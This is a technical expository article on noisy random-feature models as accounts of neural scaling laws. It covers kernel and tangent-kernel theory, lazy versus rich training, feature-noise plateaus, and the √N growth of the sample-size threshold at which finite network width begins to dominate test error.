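# Noisy random-feature models as simple accounts of neural scaling, sample-size thresholds and feature learning

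## Learning curves, kernels and random features

A noisy random-feature model is a linear regression on randomly generated features. The features carry some information about the quantity to predict, mixed with noise that changes each time the features are drawn. Deep learning theorists use the model as a stand-in for a neural network of finite size because it has an exact solution, which trained networks usually lack. The model is part of a wider effort to explain neural scaling laws, the regular decrease in a network's errors as its training data and size grow.

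A neural network passes an input through successive layers of simple units called neurons. Its width, N, is the number of neurons in each hidden layer (a layer between input and output). Training starts with random weights (the adjustable strengths of the connections) and changes them in small steps to reduce the error on P examples. A network of infinite width is easier to analyse than a real one, and on small datasets the infinite-width theory predicts the errors of wide real networks well.

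The agreement fails on larger datasets. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022), in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, trained networks of width 1,000 to reproduce polynomials of ten-dimensional inputs. At each setting they trained 400 networks, pairing each of 20 random datasets with each of 20 random initialisations, or sets of starting weights. As the dataset size P grew, the infinite-width error kept falling in proportion to 1/P², while the error of the real networks levelled off well above it. Finite width raised the error even though the networks had about a million weights and at most about 10,000 training examples, which they fitted almost perfectly.

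### Learning curves and power laws

The test error of a trained model is its average squared error on examples not used in training. A learning curve plots the test error against the sample size P. Many learning curves follow a power law, error = C × P⁻ᵇ, where C is a constant and b is the learning-curve exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(error) = log C − b log P, so a power law is a straight line of slope −b on log-log axes. If the error is 0.04 at 100 examples, it falls to 0.0004 at 1,000 examples when b = 2, but only to about 0.013 when b = 0.5.

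Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) reported in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that error falls as a power of dataset size or model size for standard networks and datasets. When the quantity being increased is the scarce one, the exponent is typically between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. When that quantity is already plentiful, the error approaches a floor, and the gap above the floor shrinks as one over the dataset size or one over the width.

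### Regression on fixed features

Explaining an exponent requires a learner whose error can be calculated, and the usual choice is regression on fixed features. A feature is any function ψⱼ(x) of the input x, and the prediction is a weighted sum, f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼψⱼ(x). With the features x and x², the model can draw parabolas, although it remains linear in its weights. Training picks the weights with the smallest squared error on the examples. If several sets of weights fit perfectly, the standard choice is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty on that sum, and the strength of the penalty is called the ridge.

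The trained model's prediction depends on the features only through their kernel, Θ(x, x′) = Σⱼ ψⱼ(x)ψⱼ(x′), which measures how similar the features of two inputs are. The prediction has the form f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢΘ(x, xᵢ), a sum over the training inputs xᵢ with coefficients cᵢ chosen to fit the training data. Kernel regression therefore works even with infinitely many features, provided there is a formula for Θ.

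Kernel regression becomes slow on large datasets because it needs the kernel between every pair of examples. In 2007, Rahimi and Recht's *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* proposed approximating the kernel with a modest number of random features and then running ordinary linear regression on them. One type of feature they used is a cosine wave, √2 cos(ω·x + u), with the frequency ω drawn at random from the Fourier transform of the desired kernel and the shift u drawn uniformly. The product of the feature's values at x and x′ equals the kernel on average. A single product is a noisy estimate, but the typical error of an average over K features shrinks as 1/√K.

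On a census dataset of 32,000 people, wave features with 500 random frequencies gave 14.9% classification errors after nine seconds of computation, against 15.1% after seven minutes for an exact kernel method. But on a forest-cover dataset, wave features gave 11.6% errors, against 2.2% for the exact method. A kernel built from finitely many random features equals the ideal kernel plus an error that differs from draw to draw, and the same is true in networks of finite width.

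### Eigenfunctions and eigenvalues

Some functions are easier to learn with a given kernel than others, depending on the kernel's eigenfunctions φₖ and eigenvalues λₖ. Averaging Θ(x, x′)φₖ(x′) over the data distribution of x′ gives λₖφₖ(x). The eigenfunctions are uncorrelated with each other, and the kernel is the sum Σₖ λₖφₖ(x)φₖ(x′). Regression with the kernel is therefore regression on the features √λₖ φₖ. To produce φₖ, the model needs a weight of 1/√λₖ, which adds 1/λₖ to the sum of squared weights. Kernel regression keeps this sum small, so it uses eigenfunctions with small eigenvalues only when the data can't be fit with smaller weights.

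Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, derived how much of each eigenfunction remains unlearned after P examples. The share left over in φₖ is approximately

1 / (1 + Pλₖ/κ)²,

times a factor common to all eigenfunctions. Here κ is an effective ridge, the explicit ridge plus a contribution from everything the model has not yet learned.

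In a simple example, a kernel has two eigenfunctions, φ₁ and φ₂, with eigenvalues λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01, the ridge is 1, and the target is φ₁ + φ₂. With P = 10 training examples, the effective ridge is 1.11, and the full formula gives a remaining squared error of 1.1% for φ₁ and 92% for φ₂, each relative to its error before training. The figure for φ₂ falls to 0.8% only at P = 1,000. An eigenfunction with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many examples to learn.

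The formula is an approximation, but it agreed with experiments. With 20-dimensional inputs and a smooth (Gaussian) kernel, the measured error dropped sharply near P = 20 and again near P = 210, which are the numbers of independent linear and quadratic functions of 20 variables. The formula also matched the error of wide networks trained on polynomials and on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Bordelon and colleagues also showed that the error in any single eigenfunction eventually falls as 1/P². Each polynomial target in the opening experiment belongs to a single eigenvalue, which is why its infinite-width curve falls as 1/P².

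### The neural tangent kernel

A network is not linear in its weights, so it takes an argument to connect it to kernels. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight θ in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. A small step that corrects the output at x′ also shifts the output at x, by an amount proportional to

Θ(x, x′) = Σ_θ (∂f(x)/∂θ) (∂f(x′)/∂θ),

where the sum runs over all the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, gave this function its name. In the limit of small steps, with yᵢ the correct output for xᵢ, the prediction at any input changes at a rate proportional to −Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)[f(xᵢ) − yᵢ]. If Θ never changed, this would be a linear equation. Its solution would end at exactly the kernel regression described above, given a network that outputs zero before training.

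In general Θ changes during training, because the derivatives depend on the weights. It is also random, because the initial weights are. Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a suitable scaling of the weights, as the width goes to infinity Θ becomes the same for every initialisation and stays constant throughout training. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) attribute the first result to the law of large numbers, since Θ is a sum over many random weights and its fluctuations average out. Θ stays constant because each neuron's activity changes less during training as its layer widens, though the small changes together are still enough to fit the data.

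At finite width N, the kernel varies across initialisations and its average shifts from the infinite-width limit. The variance is of order 1/N, so the typical fluctuation is of order 1/√N, and multiplying the width by 100 makes it ten times smaller. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated the leading correction to the average, also of order 1/N, in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*. They found that it describes sampled networks from a width of about 20 upwards.

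The 1/N rule applies to networks much wider than they are deep. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the kernel stays random even in very wide networks if the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

### Lazy and rich training

Whether the kernel changes during training depends on the scale of the model's output as well as its width. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) multiplied a model's output by a constant, here called the output scale s. When s is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a great deal, so the model can fit its data while the weights barely move. They proved that over a fixed training time the weights move by an amount of order 1/s, and that the trained model differs by a similar amount from its linearisation, the straight-line approximation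 around the initial weights. This is the lazy regime. When s is small, the weights have to move further and the features that the hidden layers compute change substantially, which is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives two adjustments that keep the comparison fair. The first subtracts the initial output, so the trained function is s[f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀)], where θ₀ are the starting weights. Without the subtraction, a lazy network would have to learn the target minus its own random initial output, which amounts to extra noise in the training data. The second divides the learning rate, the size of each training step, by s², so that early training runs at the same speed for every s.

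In the standard scaling for infinite-width kernels, Atanasov and colleagues estimated that features move at a rate of order 1/(s√N), where N is the width and s is the output scale. At width 1,000, this gives roughly 0.03 for s = 1, 0.3 for s = 0.1, and 0.002 for s = 20. An infinitely wide network with fixed s is therefore lazy. In the mean-field limit, where s shrinks as 1/√N, features keep moving even at infinite width.

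Lazy networks are easy to analyse, but they do not explain much of deep learning's success. When Chizat and colleagues pushed convolutional networks into the lazy regime, performance fell to no better than that of some classical linear methods.

Kernels remain useful in the rich regime. In the polynomial experiments, regression with the final kernel, which is the tangent kernel computed from the weights at the end of training, matched the network's test error at widths of 177, 421 and 1,000, in both lazy and rich training. This match isn't guaranteed, because the network's predictions depend on the kernel throughout training. But at least on this task, a random kernel can stand in for a trained network. The noisy random-feature model represents the kernel's randomness by adding noise to the features.

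### Splitting the test error

A trained network's prediction depends on two random draws, the dataset and the initialisation. The squared bias is the error that remains after averaging predictions over both. The rest of the error is variance, which Atanasov and colleagues divided into parts due to the dataset, the initialisation, and the interaction between them.

Suppose the correct answer at some input is 1, and consider two datasets and two initialisations:

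| | Initialisation 1 | Initialisation 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Dataset B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The mean squared error of the four predictions is 0.12. The average prediction is 0.7, which differs from the target by 0.3, so the squared bias is 0.09. The row averages each differ from 0.7 by 0.1, which gives a dataset variance of 0.01, and the column averages give an initialisation variance of 0.01. The remaining 0.01 is the interaction, which arises because initialisation matters only on dataset A.

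In an experiment, one can train several networks on the same dataset from different initialisations and average their outputs. In the example, this lowers the error from 0.12 to 0.10. From here on, "initialisation variance" means this whole reduction, 0.02 in the example, including the interaction. The threshold sample size, P*, is the sample size at which initialisation variance reaches half of the test error.

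The split explains why finite width adds error in the lazy regime. A kernel that is off by about 1/√N shifts the prediction by a similar amount, in a direction that depends on the initialisation, and squaring the shift gives an error of order 1/N. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, also found variance of order 1/N under richer training, though with a smaller coefficient in two-layer networks. In convolutional networks trained on small photographs, they found that finite width also changed the average speed of learning, and averaging many networks did not remove this distortion.

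### Capacity and source exponents

Real targets rarely consist of a single eigenfunction. The usual idealisation uses one power law for the kernel and another for the target. The kernel's eigenvalues fall as λₖ ∝ k⁻ᵃ, where a is the capacity exponent. The target's squared coefficients fall as cₖ² ∝ k⁻⁽¹⁺ᵃᵝ⁾, where cₖ is the coefficient of φₖ and β is the source exponent. When β is larger, more of the target lies in the eigenfunctions that the kernel learns first.

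The learning curve follows from the two exponents. With no noise in the data, a negligible ridge and a greater than 1, P examples teach the model roughly the first P eigenfunctions. The error is then mostly the part of the target beyond them, which shrinks as P to the power −aβ. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, review the full calculation, which gives

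b = a × min(β, 2).

When β exceeds 2, making the target easier no longer improves the exponent, because most of the error then comes from early eigenfunctions that are learned imperfectly. The calculation treats the features as Gaussian, which has been proved valid for some high-dimensional data but is known to be an assumption that can fail in low dimensions.

For a kernel with a = 2, how fast the error falls depends strongly on the target. If β = 0.5, the squared coefficients fall as 1/k², and about 6% of the target lies beyond the tenth eigenfunction. Then b = 1, so ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10. If β = 1.5, the squared coefficients fall as 1/k⁴, and only about 0.03% of the target lies beyond the tenth eigenfunction. Then b = 3, so the same increase in data reduces the error by a factor of 1,000.

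The first target (β = 0.5) is a hard task and the second (β = 1.5) an easy one, because only the second can be expressed exactly with finite weights. The squared weights needed to express a target exactly add up to Σₖ cₖ²/λₖ, its squared norm under the kernel. For β = 1.5 the terms are 1/k² and the sum is finite, about 1.64 if the constants equal 1. For β = 0.5 every term equals 1 and the sum is infinite. The dividing line is β = 1, below which the model can approach the target ever more closely but never express it with finite weights. Hard tasks can arise from simple assumptions. Bahri and colleagues gave all the features √λₖ φₖ random weights of equal typical size, which corresponds to β = (a − 1)/a, always below 1, and to b = a − 1.

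The literature uses clashing letters for these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Other letters in use |
|---|---|---|
| P | sample size | p, D |
| N | width of each hidden layer | n, w |
| K | feature count: features available to a linear readout | N, D, P |
| P* | threshold sample size | P₁⸝₂ |
| s | output scale: large is lazy, small is rich | α |
| b | learning-curve exponent at infinite width | β, α |
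| a | capacity exponent | α, b, 1 + α |
| β | source exponent | 2r |

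## The noisy random-feature model and its solution

Regression with a trained network's final kernel matches the network's test error. A theory of finite-width learning curves can therefore work with kernels, provided it describes how the kernels differ between initialisations. Atanasov and colleagues proposed the noisy random-feature model for this purpose.

### The definition

Let z be a vector of M fixed features of the input, the same for every network. In the polynomial experiments, these could be the first M eigenfunctions of the infinite-width kernel. The target is a weighted sum of them,

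y = w*·z,

where w* is a fixed list of weights. The learner does not have access to z. It has K features of its own,

ψ = Az + ε,

where A is a matrix with K rows and M columns, and ε is Gaussian noise that is independent of z. The prediction is f = w·ψ, and ridge regression on P examples sets the weights w. The fixed features are also Gaussian, with covariance matrix Σ, and the noise has covariance matrix Σ_ε. (The paper's main text writes A this way round, while its appendix uses the transpose.)

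The matrix A represents the signal in a network's features. Each row lists the weight of each fixed feature in one of the learner's features. If the target is z₁, one initialisation might supply the feature 0.9z₁ + 0.2z₂ plus noise, and another might supply 1.1z₁ − 0.1z₂ plus different noise. The noise ε represents the part of the features that carries no linear information about the target.

In a real network, this remainder is a function of the input, so the same input always produces the same value. The model instead draws fresh noise for every example. This is reasonable if the remainder is too complicated for the regression to learn from the available data.

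Training changes only the weights w. The matrix A and the noise covariance are fixed beforehand, so the model describes a network whose features have already formed. Atanasov and colleagues represented feature learning by manually strengthening the signal along the target.

### Noise from nonlinear features

One source of feature noise is the nonlinearity of neurons. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, studied features of the form h(θⱼ·x/√d), where x is an input with d coordinates, θⱼ is a random vector, and h is the activation function, the nonlinear function a neuron applies to its input. Their model is a two-layer network in which the first layer keeps its random weights and only the second layer is trained.

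When d is large, the argument of h behaves like a standard Gaussian variable g. The output then splits into a constant, a part proportional to g, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with both. The sizes of the parts are

μ₀ = E[h(g)], μ₁ = E[g h(g)], μ⋆² = E[h(g)²] − μ₀² − μ₁²,

where E denotes an average over g. The variance of the remainder is μ⋆². (Some later papers write μ⋆ for the variance itself.)

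For ReLU, h(u) = max(u, 0), the constant is μ₀ = 0.40, the linear coefficient is μ₁ = 0.5, and the remainder has variance μ⋆² = 0.5 − 0.159 − 0.25 = 0.091. The linear part has variance μ₁² = 0.25, so the remainder makes up about 27% of a ReLU feature's variance. An even function such as h(u) = |u| has μ₁ = 0, so its features contain no linear signal.

Mei and Montanari showed that the test error stays the same, in the limit of large systems, if one replaces these features with Gaussian ones. This result is an example of Gaussian equivalence. The replacement is

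h(θⱼ·x/√d) → μ₀ + μ₁ θⱼ·x/√d + μ⋆ξⱼ,

where ξⱼ is independent standard Gaussian noise. Apart from the constant, this is the noisy random-feature model. The fixed features z are the coordinates of x, the rows of A are the vectors μ₁θⱼ/√d, and the noise covariance is μ⋆² times the identity matrix.

The equivalence holds when P, K and d grow in proportion to each other. The remainder consists of quadratic and higher-order functions of the input, which far outnumber the examples. With d = 1,000 there are about 500,000 independent quadratic functions, so a few thousand examples are not enough to learn them. For the same reason, a random nonlinear part of the target acts like random errors in the training answers. In simulations with ReLU features, a linear target and P = 3d, the measured test errors agreed closely with the theory.

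Adding features reduces the effect of this noise because the noise is independent across features while the signal is shared. With K = 100d ReLU features and P much larger than K, though still proportional to d, the Gaussian model leaves about 0.4% of a linear target's variance unexplained. Doubling K roughly halves this fraction.

### Noise from a fluctuating kernel

The other source of noise is the variation of the tangent kernel across initialisations. Converting a kernel into features is ambiguous because many sets of features produce the same kernel. Applying the same rotation to every feature vector, for instance, leaves their inner products unchanged, so two networks could have identical kernels but very different features. Atanasov and colleagues removed this ambiguity by taking the square root of each kernel, which has the same eigenfunctions φₖ but eigenvalues √λₖ, and projecting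 it onto the same set of basis functions for every network. The resulting features reproduce the kernel exactly and differ between networks only because the kernels differ.

The kernel's fluctuations are of order 1/√N, which suggests feature noise of the same typical size and hence a noise variance proportional to 1/N. This is an assumption about scale and does not determine the full distribution of the features. If the list of fixed features were complete, every network feature would be an exact combination of them. The noise appears when the list stops at M, and the model treats the contribution of the omitted features as independent and Gaussian. Atanasov and colleagues expected random networks to leave a share of the target of order 1/N unexplained, but they did not derive this or the distribution of A for a real network.

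### Label noise and missing features

Unlike label noise, which is random error in the training answers, feature noise varies with the initialisation and limits accuracy even with unlimited data. Networks trained on the same dataset all learn from the same wrong answers, so averaging their predictions does not remove the effect of label noise, but more data does. In ordinary regression with K features and P examples, where P is much larger than K, label noise of variance τ² adds about τ²K/P to the error on the true target. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, that is 1% of τ².

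A shortage of features also leaves an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose there is no feature noise, the M fixed features are independent with equal variance, and A has independent Gaussian entries. If K < M, the learner has only K combinations of the fixed features, and Atanasov and colleagues calculated that this leaves a fraction 1 − K/M of the target's variance unexplained, or 10% when K = 900 and M = 1,000. This error disappears at K = M, whereas feature noise would still leave some error.

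The two effects also appear at different sample sizes. The tangent kernels in the polynomial experiments had roughly a million features, one per weight, so a shortage of features should not matter much with 10,000 examples. But the kernel's variance depends on the width, which was 1,000, and is large enough to explain an effect at much smaller sample sizes. In the model, the threshold sample size for the polynomial targets is around √N.

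### Solving for the test error

For any choice of weights w, the test error is the average of (w*·z − w·ψ)². Multiplying this out gives

E(w) = V − 2w·v + wᵀSw,

where the superscript T denotes a transpose and

- V = w*ᵀΣw* is the variance of the target;
- v = AΣw* contains the covariance of each feature with the target;
- S = AΣAᵀ + Σ_ε is the covariance matrix of the features, with signal and noise together.

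The noise changes S but not v, because it is uncorrelated with the target. With unlimited data and no ridge, regression finds the weights that minimise E(w). These are w = S⁻¹v, and the remaining error is

E∞ = V − vᵀS⁻¹v.

This is the variance of the target that is left when all K features are known. It covers both feature noise and missing features.

With P examples, the fitted weights vary from one dataset to the next. Their average is approximately

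(S + (κ/P)I)⁻¹v,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the answer that unlimited data would give with a ridge of κ/P added. The quantity κ is the effective ridge from the theory of kernel regression, and it solves

κ = ρ + Σₖ sₖ / (1 + Psₖ/κ),

where ρ is the explicit ridge and the sₖ are the eigenvalues of S. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the features along one direction. The equation is self-consistent, meaning that κ appears on both sides. One can solve it by guessing a value, calculating the right-hand side, and using the result as the next guess. With P = 10, ρ = 1 and eigenvalues 1.1 and 0.011, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.102, then 1.110, then 1.111, where it settles.

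The model fits a direction almost fully when sₖ is much larger than κ/P, and fits little of it when sₖ is much smaller.

The variation of the weights around their average adds further error. It multiplies the error of the average weights by 1/(1 − γ), where

γ = (1/P) Σₖ [Psₖ / (Psₖ + κ)]².

The term in square brackets is close to 1 for a fitted direction and close to 0 for an ignored one, so γ is roughly the number of fitted directions per training example. The weights are stable when γ is small, but as it approaches 1, small chance variations in the training data have large effects on them.

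Putting the average weights into E(w) and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives the full learning curve,

E = [V − (P/κ) vᵀ(G + G²)v] / (1 − γ), with G = (I + PS/κ)⁻¹.

Each eigenvalue of G is the unlearned fraction of one direction. As P grows with K fixed, G shrinks like κS⁻¹/P and γ goes to zero, so only E∞ remains. When A is the identity and there is no noise, the formula reduces to the earlier one for kernel regression.

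Atanasov and colleagues derived these equations with the replica method from statistical physics. They treated the weights as a physical system whose energy is the training error plus the ridge penalty, so that the fitted weights are the state of lowest energy. The test error follows from the average over datasets of ln Z, where Z is a weighted sum over all possible states. Averages of logarithms are hard to calculate, so the method uses the identity

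⟨ln Z⟩ = lim (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n as n → 0,

where the angle brackets denote an average over datasets. For a whole number n, Zⁿ describes n copies of the system with the same training data. Since the features are Gaussian, the copies' prediction errors are too, and only the correlations between them matter. In the limit of large P, M and K with fixed ratios, a single value of these correlations dominates the average.

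The method then extends the answer from whole numbers to n = 0 and assumes that all the copies are equivalent. The equivalence is plausible because ridge regression has only one best solution, but the extension to n = 0 is not rigorous. The result does agree with an expression that Loureiro and colleagues derived in 2021 for a general Gaussian model.

So far the matrix A is fixed, so the formula gives the error for one initialisation. Averaging over initialisations requires a distribution for A. Atanasov and colleagues solved the case of independent Gaussian entries, which requires four coupled equations instead of two. In large systems, almost every draw of A gives the same average test error, even though the resulting networks can make different individual predictions. The solution agreed with simulations across different feature counts, noise levels, target eigenfunctions and ridges.

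### The error plateau

The simplest version of the model has A equal to the identity, so that every fixed feature is present at its original strength. The noise has covariance Σ_ε = σ²Σ, which makes it a fixed fraction σ² of the signal in every direction. Then S = (1 + σ²)Σ, and with unlimited data a fraction

E∞/V = σ²/(1 + σ²)

of the target's variance remains. For σ² = 1/1000 this is 0.000999, or about 0.001. No amount of data brings the error below this plateau.

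A single feature shows why. Suppose the target is z, with variance 1, and the learner has only z + ε, where ε is noise with variance σ². The prediction w(z + ε) has error (1 − w)² + w²σ². Setting w = 1 removes the first term but leaves all the noise in the prediction. The error is smallest at w = 1/(1 + σ²), slightly below 1, where it equals σ²/(1 + σ²). When σ² = 1/1000, the total error is about 1/1000, and the (1 − w)² term is only about 1/1,000,000. Nearly all of the plateau comes from noise that a different initialisation would redraw, so it counts as initialisation variance.

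For finite P, the general formula simplifies to a sum over eigenfunctions, in which the fraction of φₖ remaining as error is

(gₖ² + σ²) / [(1 + σ²)(1 − γ)], with gₖ = 1/(1 + Psₖ/κ) and sₖ = (1 + σ²)λₖ.

The gₖ² term shrinks with more data, and the σ² term does not. The earlier example with two eigenfunctions shows the effect. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 and its ridge is 1. Adding noise with σ² = 0.1 changes the remaining errors as follows:

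| Sample size P | Feature noise σ² | Error in φ₁ | Error in φ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.1% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10.8% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.1% | 9.7% |

At P = 10, feature noise has a large effect on φ₁, which the model has mostly learned, but little effect on φ₂, because the model has hardly started to use that eigenfunction. This is why a finite network can match its infinite-width limit on small datasets but perform worse on larger ones.

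The pattern is similar for power laws. Take the earlier easy target, with capacity exponent a = 2 and source exponent β = 1.5, and assume infinitely many features and no explicit ridge. The test errors, as fractions of the target's variance, are:

| Sample size P | No feature noise | σ² = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0042 | 0.0061 |
| 20 | 0.00061 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0000055 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000 | 0.0000000056 | 0.0020 |

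The noisy curve levels off at about 0.002, twice σ²/(1 + σ²), because of the factor 1/(1 − γ). With infinitely many features and no ridge, the model keeps fitting new directions as the dataset grows, so γ stays close to 1/2. For a general capacity exponent a, the factor approaches a. The curve would level off at the lower value, 0.001, only with a fixed positive ridge or many more examples than features.

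With finite K and no ridge, the error also peaks at P = K, where γ reaches 1. Suppose K = 1,000, A is the identity, all the fixed features have equal variance, and σ² = 1/1000. Without noise, the error would fall steadily to zero at P = 1,000. With noise, it is 0.11 at P = 900 and about 1 at P = 999. It then falls to 0.002 at P = 2,000 and 0.0011 at P = 10,000. This rise and second fall is called double descent, and a suitable ridge removes the peak.

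In ordinary linear regression with the correct features, the peak comes from label noise. Mei and Montanari found that random-feature regression has a peak even when the labels have no noise. The features cannot express the target exactly, and near the peak the model amplifies the part they miss.

To compare the model with networks of different widths, Atanasov and colleagues used noise with covariance σ²Σ and a matrix A that kept only the leading eigenfunctions of the infinite-width kernel. With larger σ², the model's error departed from the infinite-width curve earlier and ended higher, as it did in lazy networks of smaller width. The comparison does not show whether the features of trained networks are close enough to Gaussian for the formula to apply in detail.

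### Noise as a tail of unlearnable eigenvalues

Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan re-derived the solution in their 2024 paper *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, using random matrix theory instead of the replica method. Pehlevan's research group at Harvard dates the journal version to 2026 in its online publications list.

The derivation treats the noise ε as additional inputs by combining it with the signal z into one longer vector and giving the target zero weight on the noise part. The result is an ordinary random-feature model without noise, so existing formulas for the test error apply directly.

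The derivation is most informative when the noise is independent across features and has the same variance σ² in each. In that case S = AΣAᵀ + σ²I, and the average weights become

(AΣAᵀ + (σ² + κ/P)I)⁻¹v.

The noise variance σ² adds to the effective ridge per example, κ/P. Like any ridge, it makes the regression rely less on weak directions, but it doesn't shrink as the dataset grows, as κ/P does.

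The next step is to average over a random A with independent entries. With no explicit ridge and fewer examples than features, the solution depends on a cutoff c. The model learns most of an eigenfunction if its eigenvalue λₖ is well above c, and little of it if λₖ is well below. The cutoff satisfies

P = Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + c) + T/c,

where T is the total strength of the noise, measured on the same scale as the sum of the signal's eigenvalues. The first term on the right counts the learned eigenfunctions, since each contributes nearly 1 when λₖ is large compared with c and nearly 0 when it is small. Without noise, the cutoff falls until this count equals the number of examples.

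The term T/c has the same effect as a long tail of extra eigenvalues. Suppose the kernel had n additional eigenfunctions, each with eigenvalue T/n. Each would contribute (T/n)/(T/n + c) to the count, and their total contribution would approach T/c as n grows. Feature noise is therefore equivalent to an infinite number of eigenfunctions that are individually too weak to learn. The target has no component along them, but they still use up part of the data.

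For example, suppose the signal's eigenvalues are λₖ = 1/k², which add up to 1.64, and T = 0.01, so that the noise in each feature has 0.6% of the signal's variance. At P = 100, noise moves the cutoff from the 64th eigenfunction to the 49th. At P = 10,000, it moves the cutoff from about the 6,370th to the 925th. The noise is small compared with the whole signal but large compared with the weak eigenfunctions that a larger dataset would otherwise reveal.

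With enough data, the T/c term dominates and the cutoff falls as 1/P instead of P⁻ᵃ, so the model learns new eigenfunctions more slowly. Noise with covariance σ²Σ is weak wherever the signal is weak, so it leaves the cutoff unchanged and only adds a plateau to the learning curve. The shape of the noise therefore matters as well as its total size, but the 1/N estimate for kernel fluctuations gives only the size.

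The error can also plateau when every feature has equal noise. For targets that the model can express with finite weights (β > 1), the error first falls as the dataset grows, then levels off at a height proportional to 1/K, provided P remains well below K. Initialisation variance causes this plateau, as in the earlier version of the model. Simulations with 5,000 features, averaged over 25 datasets and 25 initialisations, showed the same plateau.

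However, feature noise can reduce the harm from label noise. With no ridge and many more features than examples, a model fits its training labels exactly, including their errors. Under the power-law assumptions, fitting those errors adds a prediction error that does not shrink as P grows. Feature noise acts as an extra ridge and spreads the label errors over many weak directions, where they have less effect on new predictions. For a = 2, the prediction error from label noise then falls as 1/√P until P approaches K and the double-descent peak begins.

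## The sample size at which finite width starts to matter

The threshold sample size P* is where initialisation variance reaches half of the test error. In symbols, let E₁(P) be the average test error of a single network trained on P examples, and let Ē(P) be that of a combined prediction, the mean output of many such networks with the same training data but different initialisations. The initialisation variance is E₁ − Ē, so P* is the sample size at which

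Ē(P*) / E₁(P*) = 1/2.

Combining many lazy networks almost recovers the infinite-width prediction, so at P* a single lazy network has about twice the infinite-width error. In the variance-dominated regime beyond P*, most of the error comes from the random starting weights. Atanasov and colleagues originally called this regime variance-limited, but Bahri and colleagues use that term for how the error approaches its floor as data or model size, whichever is more plentiful, grows.

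Experiments can average only a limited number of networks. The mean of 20 networks still contains a twentieth of the initialisation variance, so if its error is half that of a single network, this variance accounts for about 53% of the single network's error, rather than 50%.

### Measuring the threshold

Atanasov and colleagues measured P* in their polynomial experiments. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere in ten dimensions. Each target had the form y = Q(u·x), where u is a random direction and Q is a Gegenbauer polynomial. On the sphere, functions of this form are eigenfunctions of every kernel that depends only on the angle between two inputs, including the infinite-width tangent kernel.

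The networks had ReLU neurons and, in most runs, two hidden layers. The main experiments covered every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Degree of the polynomial | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Sample size P | 15 values from 30 to 10,000, evenly spaced on a log scale |
| Width N | 6 values from 30 to 2,150, evenly spaced on a log scale |
| Output scale s | 0.1, 0.5, 1, 10, 20 |
| Repetitions | 20 datasets × 20 initialisations |

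This makes 1,800 settings with 400 networks each, for a total of up to 720,000 trained networks. The researchers trained each network until its mean squared training error reached 10⁻⁶, and discarded some that had not reached this level after 30,000 steps. The comparison curve came from regression with the exact infinite-width kernel.

Lazy networks never did better than the infinite-width kernel. At large P, combining 20 of them lowered the error close to the infinite-width curve, so the gap came mainly from initialisation variance. Averaging over training sets instead helped little, which rules out the random choice of examples as the main cause.

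Rich networks beat the infinite-width kernel over an intermediate range of sample sizes P. The target depends on only one direction in a ten-dimensional space, and a network can exploit this by changing its features, which a fixed kernel cannot do. Rich networks beat the kernel more easily when the inputs had 25 or 50 dimensions, and deeper ones did so over a wider range of P. With enough data, however, rich networks also fell behind the kernel.

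The researchers estimated P* by interpolating between the measured sample sizes. At a fixed output scale, P* grew roughly as √N. At a fixed width, P* was larger in richer networks, whose features align more closely with the target.

The widths differ by a factor of about 70, so a square-root law predicts thresholds that differ by a factor of only about eight. Neighbouring sample sizes differ by a factor of 1.5, which is close enough to distinguish √N growth from growth proportional to N, but not to determine the exponent precisely.

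### Where the square root comes from

For lazy networks, a short calculation explains the √N law. Write X for the training inputs and y for their correct outputs. With no ridge, kernel regression predicts

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ y,

where Θ(x, X) lists the kernel values between x and each training input, and Θ(X, X) is the matrix of kernel values among the training inputs. The kernel of one network of width N is Θ∞ + Δ/√N. Here Θ∞ is the infinite-width kernel, and Δ varies with the initialisation but has a typical size that does not depend on N. To leading order, the network's prediction differs from the infinite-width one by

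(1/√N) [Δ(x, X) − Θ∞(x, X) Θ∞(X, X)⁻¹ Δ(X, X)] Θ∞(X, X)⁻¹ y.

At this order Δ averages to zero over initialisations, so the differences cancel in a combined prediction. Their squares do not cancel, and they add an error of order 1/N to each network:

E₁ ≈ E∞(P) + C′/N,

where E∞ is the infinite-width error and C′ is a constant. If E∞ = C × P⁻ᵇ, the two terms are equal at

P* = (CN/C′)^(1/b).

For the polynomial targets, b = 2, so P* grows as √N and quadrupling the width doubles P*. If the dataset grows tenfold, the network must be a hundred times wider to stay below the threshold. With two hidden layers, that means about ten thousand times as many weights.

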